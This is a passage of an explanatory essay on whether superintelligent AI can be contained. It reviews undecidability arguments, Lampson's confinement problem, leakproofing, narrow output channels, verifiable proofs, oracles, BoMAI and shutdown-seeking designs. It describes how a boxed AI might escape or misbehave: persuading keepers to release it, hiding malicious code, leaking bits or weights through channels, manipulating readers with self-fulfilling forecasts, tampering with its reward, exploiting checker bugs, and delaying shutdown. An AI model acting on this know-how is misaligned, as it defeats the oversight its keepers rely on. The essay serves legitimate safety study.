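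That much holds, but it does not follow that every superintelligence is an unsolvable instance. The assumption concerns what a system could run, whereas harm depends on what it does. A program that runs any code its users submit and prints the result, but never calls the harmful operation in its language, satisfies the assumption. It is still harmless, for the same reason as step 1 of HaltHarm. For a case to be undecidable, whether the system does harm must also depend on how an arbitrary computation turns out.

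The journal version is a little more cautious than the preprint. The preprint calls containment impossible in principle, while the journal version limits this to "total containment". It also adds that people can look for approximate solutions, with an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but is never zero. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, presents a result about checking programs as one about control in general.

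### Rice's theorem and busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, a more general result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Examples of such properties are printing the letter X at some point and, for a password checker, accepting exactly one password. The proof can use the same trick as HaltHarm, with the behaviour in question replacing the harmful step.

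The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, which another program can count. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since "displays superintelligence" is a property of behaviour. The theorem rules out a program that can read any system's code and always classify it correctly, but people can still learn about behaviour in other ways. For example, a company can give its newest model problems that no human has solved and see how it does.

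"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" uses "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard such questions get. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a group of rules for each of its "states". Among machines with the same number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most marks. If people knew the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes on a blank tape before stopping, they could settle the halting problem for any n-state machine on a blank tape by running it for one step longer. No program can settle that problem for every n, so no program can compute the maximum for every n.

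For machines with one, two, three and four states, the maximum is 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, the five-state case was unsolved, and about 40 machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. The researchers thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence for harm would be even harder.

An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps. A computer has checked the full proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. Because no single method can decide whether every machine stops, contributors wrote many partial methods, each handling a large family of machines, and proved separately that the last 13 never stop. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in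 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state maximum.

People can therefore settle every case in a very large set of programs without a universal method, but the work gets hard quickly. One of the last 13 machines falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found out by running it that it never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state case as unsolved and explains that settling it requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. A 25-state machine can search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture.

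Size alone does not make a program unpredictable, though. A machine with a million states may pass through each state once and then stop, and anyone who reads its table of rules can see that it will.

### Every program and a given program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, raised the best-known objection within weeks of the journal version. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know whether a particular program is harmful, and they can often find out. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER added that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

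Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can fully control advanced AI, agrees in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that researchers need not face an arbitrary AI "as if gifted to us by aliens", because they can design one with the safety properties they want. But he expects that in practice they will face one anyway, because few AI researchers work on safety. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have at most about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which would otherwise be an arbitrary system.

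The estimate is rough even as a guess about who will build AGI, and it uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the proof. An AI whose makers neglected safety is still one particular program, which other people can study.

Yampolskiy would do better to point to how developers make current models. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line, and then try to work out what they have made. CSER observes that engineers can write code so that others can verify it, but that is not much help with such a system. The difficulty is severe, but it comes from how people build AI, so better methods might overcome it, which they could not do if the problem were undecidable.

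CSER also observed that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Ordinary software such as a word processor is therefore unlikely to have this property, but a superintelligence could make the effort. Melo and colleagues describe a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on itself, and then does the opposite of what the checker reports. A contained AI that writes software for its keepers could in principle hide something similar in the code. The keepers could not predict every program of this kind, but they could refuse to run any program whose behavior they could not predict.

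### Computers of limited size

Turing's machines have unlimited tape, but real computers have limited memory. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it runs without new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. So if it has not stopped after 2^M steps, it never will. The halting problem is therefore decidable for computers with a fixed amount of memory, and the proof about harm does not apply to them.

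In practice this helps little. A computer with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters, has roughly 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer in this way takes a much larger computer, and checking that one would take a still larger one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on finite size. For any one finite arrangement of hardware and surroundings, an exhaustive search can decide whether a safety property holds. But the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every such property, whether it holds across all possible finite arrangements. An AI that keeps rewriting itself may keep moving to arrangements that nobody has searched.

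Some single searches would also take impractically long if a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of computation is true. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no checker can be all three of sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (passing every safe one) and fast. This doesn't rule out a checker that is sound and fast but rejects some safe systems.

### A checker that may refuse

Harm, the program Alfonseca and colleagues define, must correctly classify every program as harmful or safe. People trying to contain an AI need only a checker that never approves a harmful program, even if it returns "don't know" for some safe programs and refuses to run them.

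Suppose the programs control a hospital pump. Each one reads a whole number x, from 0 to 5, off a dial and sets a dose, and any dose above 10 harms the patient. Without running a program, the checker works out the lowest and highest doses its instructions could produce. It treats each appearance of x as a separate unknown and assumes the program reaches its last line. It passes the program only if the highest dose is 10 or less.

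| Program | Doses it really gives | Range the checker works out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose = x + 3 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 8 | Pass |
| dose = x + 8 | 8 to 13 | 8 to 13 | Refuse |
| dose = x − x + 9 | Always 9 | 4 to 14 | Refuse |
| Run T on I, then dose = 50 | 50 if T stops, otherwise none | 50 | Refuse |

The program with x − x is safe, because x − x is always zero. But the checker treats the two x's as different numbers, so it allows for any result from −5 to 5. Adding 9 gives a range that goes above the limit, and the checker rejects the program. It never accepts an unsafe program, because its range always includes every dose the program can give. The last program is a version of HaltHarm. The checker rejects it without determining whether T stops, so it never has to solve the halting problem.

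A programmer could add a rule that x − x equals zero, and the checker would then pass the third program as well. Further rules would let more safe programs through. The theorem rules out only a version that passes all the safe programs and no harmful ones, since that version would be Harm.

Most of the methods in Blanchard and colleagues' five-state busy beaver proof find a convenient set that includes every situation a machine can reach. If the machine does not stop in any situation in the set, it never stops. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the program's execution, but these methods show that a partial solution does not have to.

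Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, raised a practical objection in the Max Planck Society's press release. If the containment algorithm gave no answer, he said, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. The keepers can solve this with a time limit, for example by treating an hour without an answer as a refusal. Rahwan and his co-authors also say the error rate can never reach zero, but this is less alarming than it sounds, because the keepers can arrange for every error to be a refusal of something safe.

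In the extreme case, a box blocks everything, and its version of Control disables every run. The theorem does not rule out such a box, because Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if its keepers can stop it when they have reason to predict harm and a control strategy "allows it otherwise". Their proof also depends on isolation working, since T must be unable to hurt anyone while it runs. The theorem is about the decision to release an AI, and in the journal version they start by supposing that people can contain a superintelligence perfectly, then ask whether those people could verify that it was safe to let out.

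Refusal depends on having a test for harm, a weakness that the theorem does not address. The pump's checker works because harm there means a number above 10, but nobody has a comparable test for harm in general. An AI's advice, for example, might do damage only through what people later did with it. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by explicitly instructing their program to harm humans. Somebody who could solve the halting problem would still have to specify what Harm should look for. One alternative is to verify the walls of the box instead of the AI inside (see "The case that containment can work within limits").

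### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose that developers build only AIs that are certain to stop, starting from components with proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties. A standard neural network is already certain to stop, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations for each input.

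If the input is L bits long, somebody could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check each output. For a page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, that means 2^16,000 inputs, so the question is decidable but nobody could finish the check. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" program inspects each output as the network produces it, and if the judge rejects it, the system releases a harmless substitute. Every output that leaves the system then meets the judge's criteria, whatever happens inside the network. They call the result aligned, but it is closer to containment, because the filter limits what gets out without changing the network's aims.

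The guarantee weakens when developers turn a model into an agent, which runs in a loop, uses tools and decides when it has finished. The loop may run forever even though each run of the model stops, and a judge that approves each output separately has not assessed their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They suggest a limit on the order of 2^80 steps, which a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would reach in about two weeks.

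They acknowledge that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment decidable but does not make the AI aligned, because a program can do a great deal of harm before it stops. They also regard the judge as the main difficulty in practice, since it again requires a definition of harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered proposals of this kind in a 2016 preprint, nine years before Melo and colleagues published theirs. They wrote that engineers can verify programs from highly restricted classes, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They thought this was unavoidable if people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

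This fails as a reply to time limits, because a program that finishes its work in a week gives the same answer under a two-week limit. A rule that every program must stop eventually therefore excludes nothing that people could use. A powerful programming language also doesn't make every program written in it unpredictable. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes.

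The reply is much stronger against restrictions that would make checking quick enough to be practical. Engineers have verified operating systems and train schedules, but no one has verified the overall behaviour of a large AI model working in the open world. A system simple enough to verify today might well be too simple for the work Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind.

### What the theorem gives to Musk's claim

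Musk can cite the theorem as proof that nobody will ever build a universal scanner, a program that reads any AI's code and always reports correctly whether that AI will do harm. Faster computers will not remove this limit, and a superintelligence could not write the scanner either.

The theorem does not support the most important part of Musk's claim, the gap in intelligence. A laptop with enough memory can run any program, including harmful ones, so it meets the same assumption as the superintelligence. If the theorem showed that people could not contain a superintelligence, it would also show that they could not contain a laptop, which they can do by turning off its wireless connection and locking it in a drawer. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen.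 They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, and they may be right, but the reason would be its capability rather than anything Turing proved.

Rice's theorem also applies to Musk's preferred remedy, an AI with the right values. Acting on the right values is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no program can decide which AIs have it. If undecidability were a good reason to give up on containing a superintelligence, it would be an equally good reason to give up on checking that it has good values.

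## The argument that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless

A box that blocks everything an AI does is safe, but it makes the AI useless. To get any work out of the system, its owners have to let something through, and critics of containment argue that this opening defeats the purpose of the box. Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s.

### Lampson's confinement problem

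Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how people could use a program without trusting its owner. Suppose a company wants to run its payroll through another firm's tax program. The program has to see the salaries, but the company wants it to return the tax figures and pass nothing to the other firm. Lampson wanted a method of confinement that would prevent any program from leaking data, even though some programs might stop working under it.

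Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this rule total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because even an ordinary program relies on the operating system to read files and get processor time, and these interactions can reveal information to other users of the machine.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. *Storage channels* are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read, such as shared files. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. *Covert channels* are things nobody intended to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the computer.

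Lampson's alternative to total isolation was to let the customer decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the owner could accept it or refuse the job. The operating system would hold the program to the customer's specification, even if that meant slowing it down. Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", though he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system. If closing a channel cost too much, the customer could limit its capacity instead. He estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce what it could leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit can answer one yes-or-no question.

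Lampson was trying to stop a program from passing information to anyone except the customer, and he put no limit on what it could give the customer. In AI containment the keepers are the customer, and much of the worry is about what they will do after reading the answer. Lampson noted that a program might not perform as advertised, and he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. But he pointed out that wrong answers leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. That evidence is less useful with a superintelligence, because its keepers may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong.

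### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered confining the kind of AI that Good had described, one that designs ever more intelligent successors. Many writers call the resulting runaway growth in intelligence the singularity. Chalmers suggested that researchers first build such systems inside a simulated world and watch how they behaved before giving them access to the real one. Ideally nothing would get out of the simulation, and he called this ideal a "leakproof" singularity. He then argued that it was impossible, or at least pointless:

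1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it.
3. Observing it lets information out, and that information affects them.
4. So an AI from which nothing leaks is of no use to them.

Chalmers thought the keepers would also have to stop information from leaking in. A superintelligence that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and act in whatever way would lead them to release it, even if nobody spoke to it. He therefore advised against communicating with such a system, and wanted its world to contain as few hints as possible that anyone had designed it. Developers who train their models on human writing let this kind of information in from the start.

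The four steps are hard to fault, but their conclusion applies only to a system from which nothing leaks. Containment allows the channels that the keepers choose, just as a useful bank vault opens for the right people. To show that containment fails, a critic must also show that even a small, chosen opening would let the AI get its way.

Chalmers did believe this of a superintelligence, since he expected it to work out what would persuade its keepers (see "Could people be talked into letting an AI out?"). He was more hopeful about the systems that would come before it. He thought that if their keepers avoided communicating with them, researchers could probably study them safely for at least an initial period. If the researchers disliked what they saw, they could leave the systems in isolation or slow the simulation down.

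### Yampolskiy's reply

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) treated Chalmers's ideal as an engineering problem and proposed a protocol for using a confined AI. Some information must get out, so the protocol keeps the amount as small as possible. The AI answers only questions with two possible answers that seem about equally likely, so each answer is a single bit. Experts first review each question for safety, and people must be able to compute the answer independently. Yampolskiy believed the protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI knew every detail of it.

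If people must be able to compute the answer themselves, they may not need a superintelligence. This requirement makes most sense for answers that people could obtain only slowly or at great expense. For example, a laboratory that can afford only one of two ten-year projects could use a one-bit answer from the AI to choose between them. The laboratory would eventually learn whether the chosen project succeeded, but only after following the AI's advice for ten years.

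Yampolskiy did not expect the protocol to hold forever. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay on the same proposals, he calls long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He later defined the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. By that definition, a box that holds but provides no benefit does not solve the problem. The section "The case that containment can work within limits" covers other designs for question-answering AIs, or oracles.

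### What a narrow channel can carry

Suppose keepers ask a contained AI twenty yes-or-no questions. The answers total 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text at 8 bits a letter. But there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers, so the AI can pick out one of about a million messages. If the keepers have a list of a million molecules that might make good drugs, twenty answers are enough to select the one they will manufacture.

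The figure of a million is the number of options the AI has, not a measure of how harmful they are. The AI can choose only from the keepers' list. If every molecule on the list is safe, the worst it can do is waste their time, but if one is a slow poison, it might choose that one. If the keepers ask whether to open the box, a single bit is enough to get the AI released.

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) makes a similar objection to Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a file, but an agent with aims can use the few available bits to do so. One bit can reveal whether somebody has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. The receiver must know what the bit refers to, but Schroeder de Witt argues that two capable agents can often work this out from shared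 background knowledge, without sending anything extra.

Limiting capacity does limit harm if the harm requires many bits. Copying a model's weights is a good example, since a small fraction of them is of little use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

Suppose the only way out is a screen that displays 1,600 bits a second. That is 200 characters, far more than anyone can read in a second. Sending the whole model through it would take

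(1.6 × 10^13) / 1,600 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years.

The same screen could transmit the twenty answers in an eightieth of a second and a 3,000-character page of advice in fifteen seconds. It therefore protects well against copying the model but hardly at all against bad advice.

The 317 years also apply only to that one screen. A public model sending text at this rate to a million people at once would output 1.6 × 10^13 bits in under three hours, though somebody would have to collect it all. The weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so limiting the screen's output would not stop an employee from carrying them out. The AI also might not need to send a complete copy of itself. A model with ten billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take about 289 days to send through that screen.

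### Answers that people can check

A narrow channel is more useful if the AI's keepers do not have to trust what comes through it. An answer that takes great ability to find may still be easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, no matter who suggested them or why.

The mathematician Terence Tao discusses a much harder case in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that take several numbers and return just as many. According to the conjecture, such a function can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The determinant measures how the function stretches or shrinks small regions. AI found a counterexample in 2026. People can check it just by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the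 same output.

Most mathematical results need a proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that a small program called the kernel checks each proof, and that people can also export proofs and check them with independent programs. These checks do not depend on whether the author of a proof was honest.

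AI has made formal proofs far easier to produce. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had taken 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean code.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% came with Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete certificate of correctness. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none had come with Lean code.

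People still have some checking to do. In *Palomar*, a post about a new registry of Lean proofs, Tao (2026) lists three things to verify: that Lean accepts the proof, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that the formal statement means what its author says it means. Only a person who understands the subject can really settle the last of these. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. But if a mistake made the statement too easy to prove, Lean could accept a correct but worthless proof.

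Xena reports that about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Other statements are very long. To be sure that a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

The checking software can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving what they had asked for, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being told to. Breitner responded with a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann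 hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Checking an AI-written proof can itself require containment. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the Fermat proof, the author ran the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

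Keepers could combine a checker with a channel that carries a single bit. They would write the statement, the AI would write the proof, and the checker, inside the sealed room, would send out one bit to report whether the proof was valid. The proof itself would never leave the room. At 40 characters a line, the Fermat proof would otherwise take about a month to pass through the 1,600-bit screen. The AI could withhold a proof, but if the checker is sound, it could not get a false statement accepted. This may be enough for engineers who want to know whether a design for flight software meets its specification. Mathematicians would be less satisfied, since they usually want to know why a theorem is true.

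Keepers can sometimes check a claim without seeing a proof. Suppose an AI tells a colour-blind keeper that two balls have different colours. The keeper hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and then asks the AI whether they were swapped. If the balls look identical, the AI can only guess, and its chance of being right twenty times in a row is one in 1,048,576. Twenty correct one-bit answers therefore establish the claim almost beyond doubt. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof, and *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes using the technique to reduce the hazards of dealing with a more capable AI. It works only for claims that people can turn into a test of this kind.

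### Strategy, medicine and the limits of checking

The uselessness argument therefore fails for a substantial class of work, including proofs, counterexamples, timetables that must avoid clashes, and programs that must meet an exact specification. In each case, people can state in advance what would count as a right answer and test for it without relying on the AI.

People can seldom verify an AI's strategic advice before acting on it. A chess player can confirm a forced mate in three moves by working through every reply, but has to trust a quiet move whose benefit appears only thirty moves later. Plans for war and business are even harder to check, because nobody has a complete list of the other side's possible replies. A government cannot fight the same war both with and without the AI's plan, and it sees the results only after carrying the plan out.

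Researchers can check a new drug to some extent. They can test in a laboratory whether the molecule attaches to its target, and run clinical trials that compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not. But trials take years, put volunteers at risk and miss rare effects. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of never appearing among 3,000 patients. Researchers can assume that nobody designed an ordinary drug's side effects to escape detection in the trial, but they could not safely assume that about a drug designed by an AI they distrusted.

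A correct answer may also be dangerous. If an AI proved that some quick method factors very large numbers, the checker Lean could confirm the proof, and anyone who learned the method could break much of the encryption in use. The AI's keepers would have to consider what people might do with each result before releasing it, even if they were sure it was true.

Alfonseca and colleagues warn that completely isolating a superintelligence, for example in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, could mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. They hope it would help with large social problems, but people can usually check only parts of an answer to such a problem. Musk expects AI to run factories and markets, which would also involve constant decisions that nobody could verify before acting on them. An owner who accepted only checkable answers would have a useful machine but would forgo most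 of this work, and would be under commercial pressure to loosen the restrictions (see "Would companies and governments keep a capable AI contained?").

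## The case that containment can work within limits

Manufacturers rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a skilled burglar with good tools. A jeweller who buys a thirty-minute safe knows that a burglar could open it in an hour, and so pays a guard to check it every twenty minutes. The case for containing AI is similar. A box that couldn't hold every possible mind forever is still worth having if it can hold one particular system for as long as a particular job takes.

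A laboratory might want to keep a new model off the internet during two weeks of testing and release only a score. It can assess whether its containment is adequate for that purpose without knowing whether anyone could contain a superintelligence permanently. The proof that no program can classify every AI doesn't prevent that assessment either. Some researchers have proposed stronger containment for such purposes, and others have looked for ways to leave the system with no reason to escape.

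### Oracles and test containers

An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions, a name that LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* credits to Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) assumed an AI that could act only by answering questions and reviewed ways to control it, including physical security, limits on which questions to ask, and "utility indifference", which means adjusting a system's goals so that it neither gains nor loses from some event, such as a shutdown. They claimed only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and thought it could still be dangerous because people act on its answers.

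An oracle rewarded for correct forecasts may have a motive to give answers that make themselves come true. Suppose its keepers ask whether a certain bank will fail this month. If it answers yes and they publish the answer, frightened depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down, and the oracle collects its reward. A later design addresses this by making the reward depend only on the accuracy of answers that no person reads. A random device hides, say, one answer in a hundred. At the end of the month, a program compares each hidden answer with what happened and sets the reward. Answers that the keepers read earn a fixed amount, right or wrong. The oracle therefore does best to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

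This removes the motive to manipulate readers, as long as the reward actually drives the system. It works only for questions that later events will settle, and it doesn't prevent readers from misusing an accurate forecast.

In 2017, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy published *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, which is about testing an AI rather than consulting it. They wanted sandbox software in which researchers could study programs of any level of intelligence. It would protect against information leaks, cyberattacks from inside the sandbox and attempts to manipulate the researchers. They offered a degree of safety without proof, and such software can guard only against routes its designers have thought of. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, counts the guidelines among tripwire approaches. He points out that an AI's keepers may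 not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the motive to escape. They consider a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to prefer actions that bring it more reward. If such an agent became powerful enough, it could get more reward than its tasks offer by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward, setting it to the maximum and preventing anyone from interfering. They designed an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that would have no reason to do this.

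BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies along with a reward between 0 and 1. This continues for a fixed number of steps, which make up an episode. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but the button ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0. The argument then runs as follows:

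1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to get as much reward as possible in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no change in the outside world can help BoMAI get more of the reward it is after.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and, after step 40, BoMAI works out a message that would persuade the operator to leave and connect it to the internet. Sending the message then would end the episode, so BoMAI would lose up to 60 points that nothing it did online could recover. If it waited until step 100, it would lose nothing by sending the message, but it would gain nothing either. BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no reason to attack it or to be careful with it.

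The room still matters because if a signal got out during an episode, someone outside might respond in a way that raised the reward before the episode ended. That possibility would again give BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues describe a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. A metal cage keeps radio signals in. If air gets into either vacuum, the machinery erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's.

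Their case for the room rests on the assumptions that information can travel only by waves in matter, moving objects, light or gravitational waves, and that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with just a body and some clothes. They also consider whether the operator could signal by moving to block neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, but a person stops only about one every few years.

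Cohen and colleagues find two gaps in their own four-step argument. One is that BoMAI has to learn how the world works and may start out with false beliefs. The argument requires BoMAI to believe the fourth step, which it may not do at first even if the step is true.

The other gap is that the rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter. BoMAI might infer that its reward is the number in memory rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both interpretations fit everything BoMAI has seen, so it cannot learn from experience which is right.

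Their solution is to bias BoMAI towards pictures of the world that use little memory during an episode. If outside events can affect the current reward, BoMAI's picture has to keep track of them while the episode runs. If they cannot, the picture can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the starting weight of each picture shrink with the number of memory cells it uses:

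weight ∝ β^(number of cells), with β between 0 and 1

A picture that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight if β is 1/2, and with 10^−20 of it if β is 1/10.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onward BoMAI plans only with pictures of the world in which outside events cannot change its reward. The proof assumes that any accurate picture in which outside events can change the reward takes more memory than the true one. To support this assumption, they looked at programs that had done well on ten simple simulated tasks. Tasks that took more numbers to describe generally needed larger neural networks. The widest layer had 8 units for a swinging pendulum, which takes three numbers, and 1,600 for a robot walking an obstacle course, which takes 24. But an easier walking task also took 24 numbers and needed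 only 400 units, so the relationship is loose. They call the evidence preliminary, and tasks like the pendulum are much simpler than modeling the world.

The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues can argue only informally. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside to make plans there. In some episodes a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Its designers call it "wildly intractable" and hope that practical systems can borrow its features.

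The guarantee doesn't cover BoMAI's answers. The operator rewards convincing answers, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think this is acceptable because operators who discover a faulty answer will judge the next one better. That is reasonable for most mistakes, but not if the first faulty answer is a vaccine that spreads a disease. Even with no incentive to spread the disease, BoMAI would have had no reason to check whether the vaccine did.

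Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe two variants that aim at correct answers. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent gives the operator information, and the operator estimates how likely some event is. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happens. An estimate of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, so the agent does best by leaving the operator well informed. The agent has to forecast events, but its designers have it treat the record of events as something it cannot influence, so it has no reason to rig them.

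### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also focuses on the AI's motive, but proposes making its main goal to be switched off. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had discussed a similar idea. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple, fast off switch between them. Its builders make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to worry them can get through it to the switch. An AI that cannot reach the switch pursues its secondary goal of being useful.

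For example, the builders could set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit triggers its shutdown. Once the AI had free access to the web, or could persuade someone to open a page, it could switch itself off immediately. If it really had the goal they gave it, it would have no reason to use its new ability for anything else.

Conitzer shows informally that people who used this method would never create a dangerous AI, provided that four things are true:

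1. Every dangerous capability comes with an easier way through the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous AI, developers will build and evaluate one that is just capable enough to get through.
3. That AI will press the switch at once.
4. People will then stop building stronger ones.

Suppose for simplicity that a single number measures capability, and that an AI can get through the inner sandbox at 60 and becomes dangerous at 80. Developers who test systems at 50 and then 65 get their warning at 65. If they jump from 55 to 85, the first system able to reach the switch is already dangerous. It may still press the switch, but the argument no longer shows that the developers are safe.

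Conitzer doesn't think the four conditions are easy to meet. The builders may overlook a dangerous capability. After a shutdown, they may strengthen the inner sandbox and try again until something goes wrong. If its earlier training had taught it to complete every task, the AI might delay its shutdown to finish other work. It might also act in the world to help other AIs shut down, hoping they would do the same for it. People could also come to depend on an AI that one day reached its shutdown switch.

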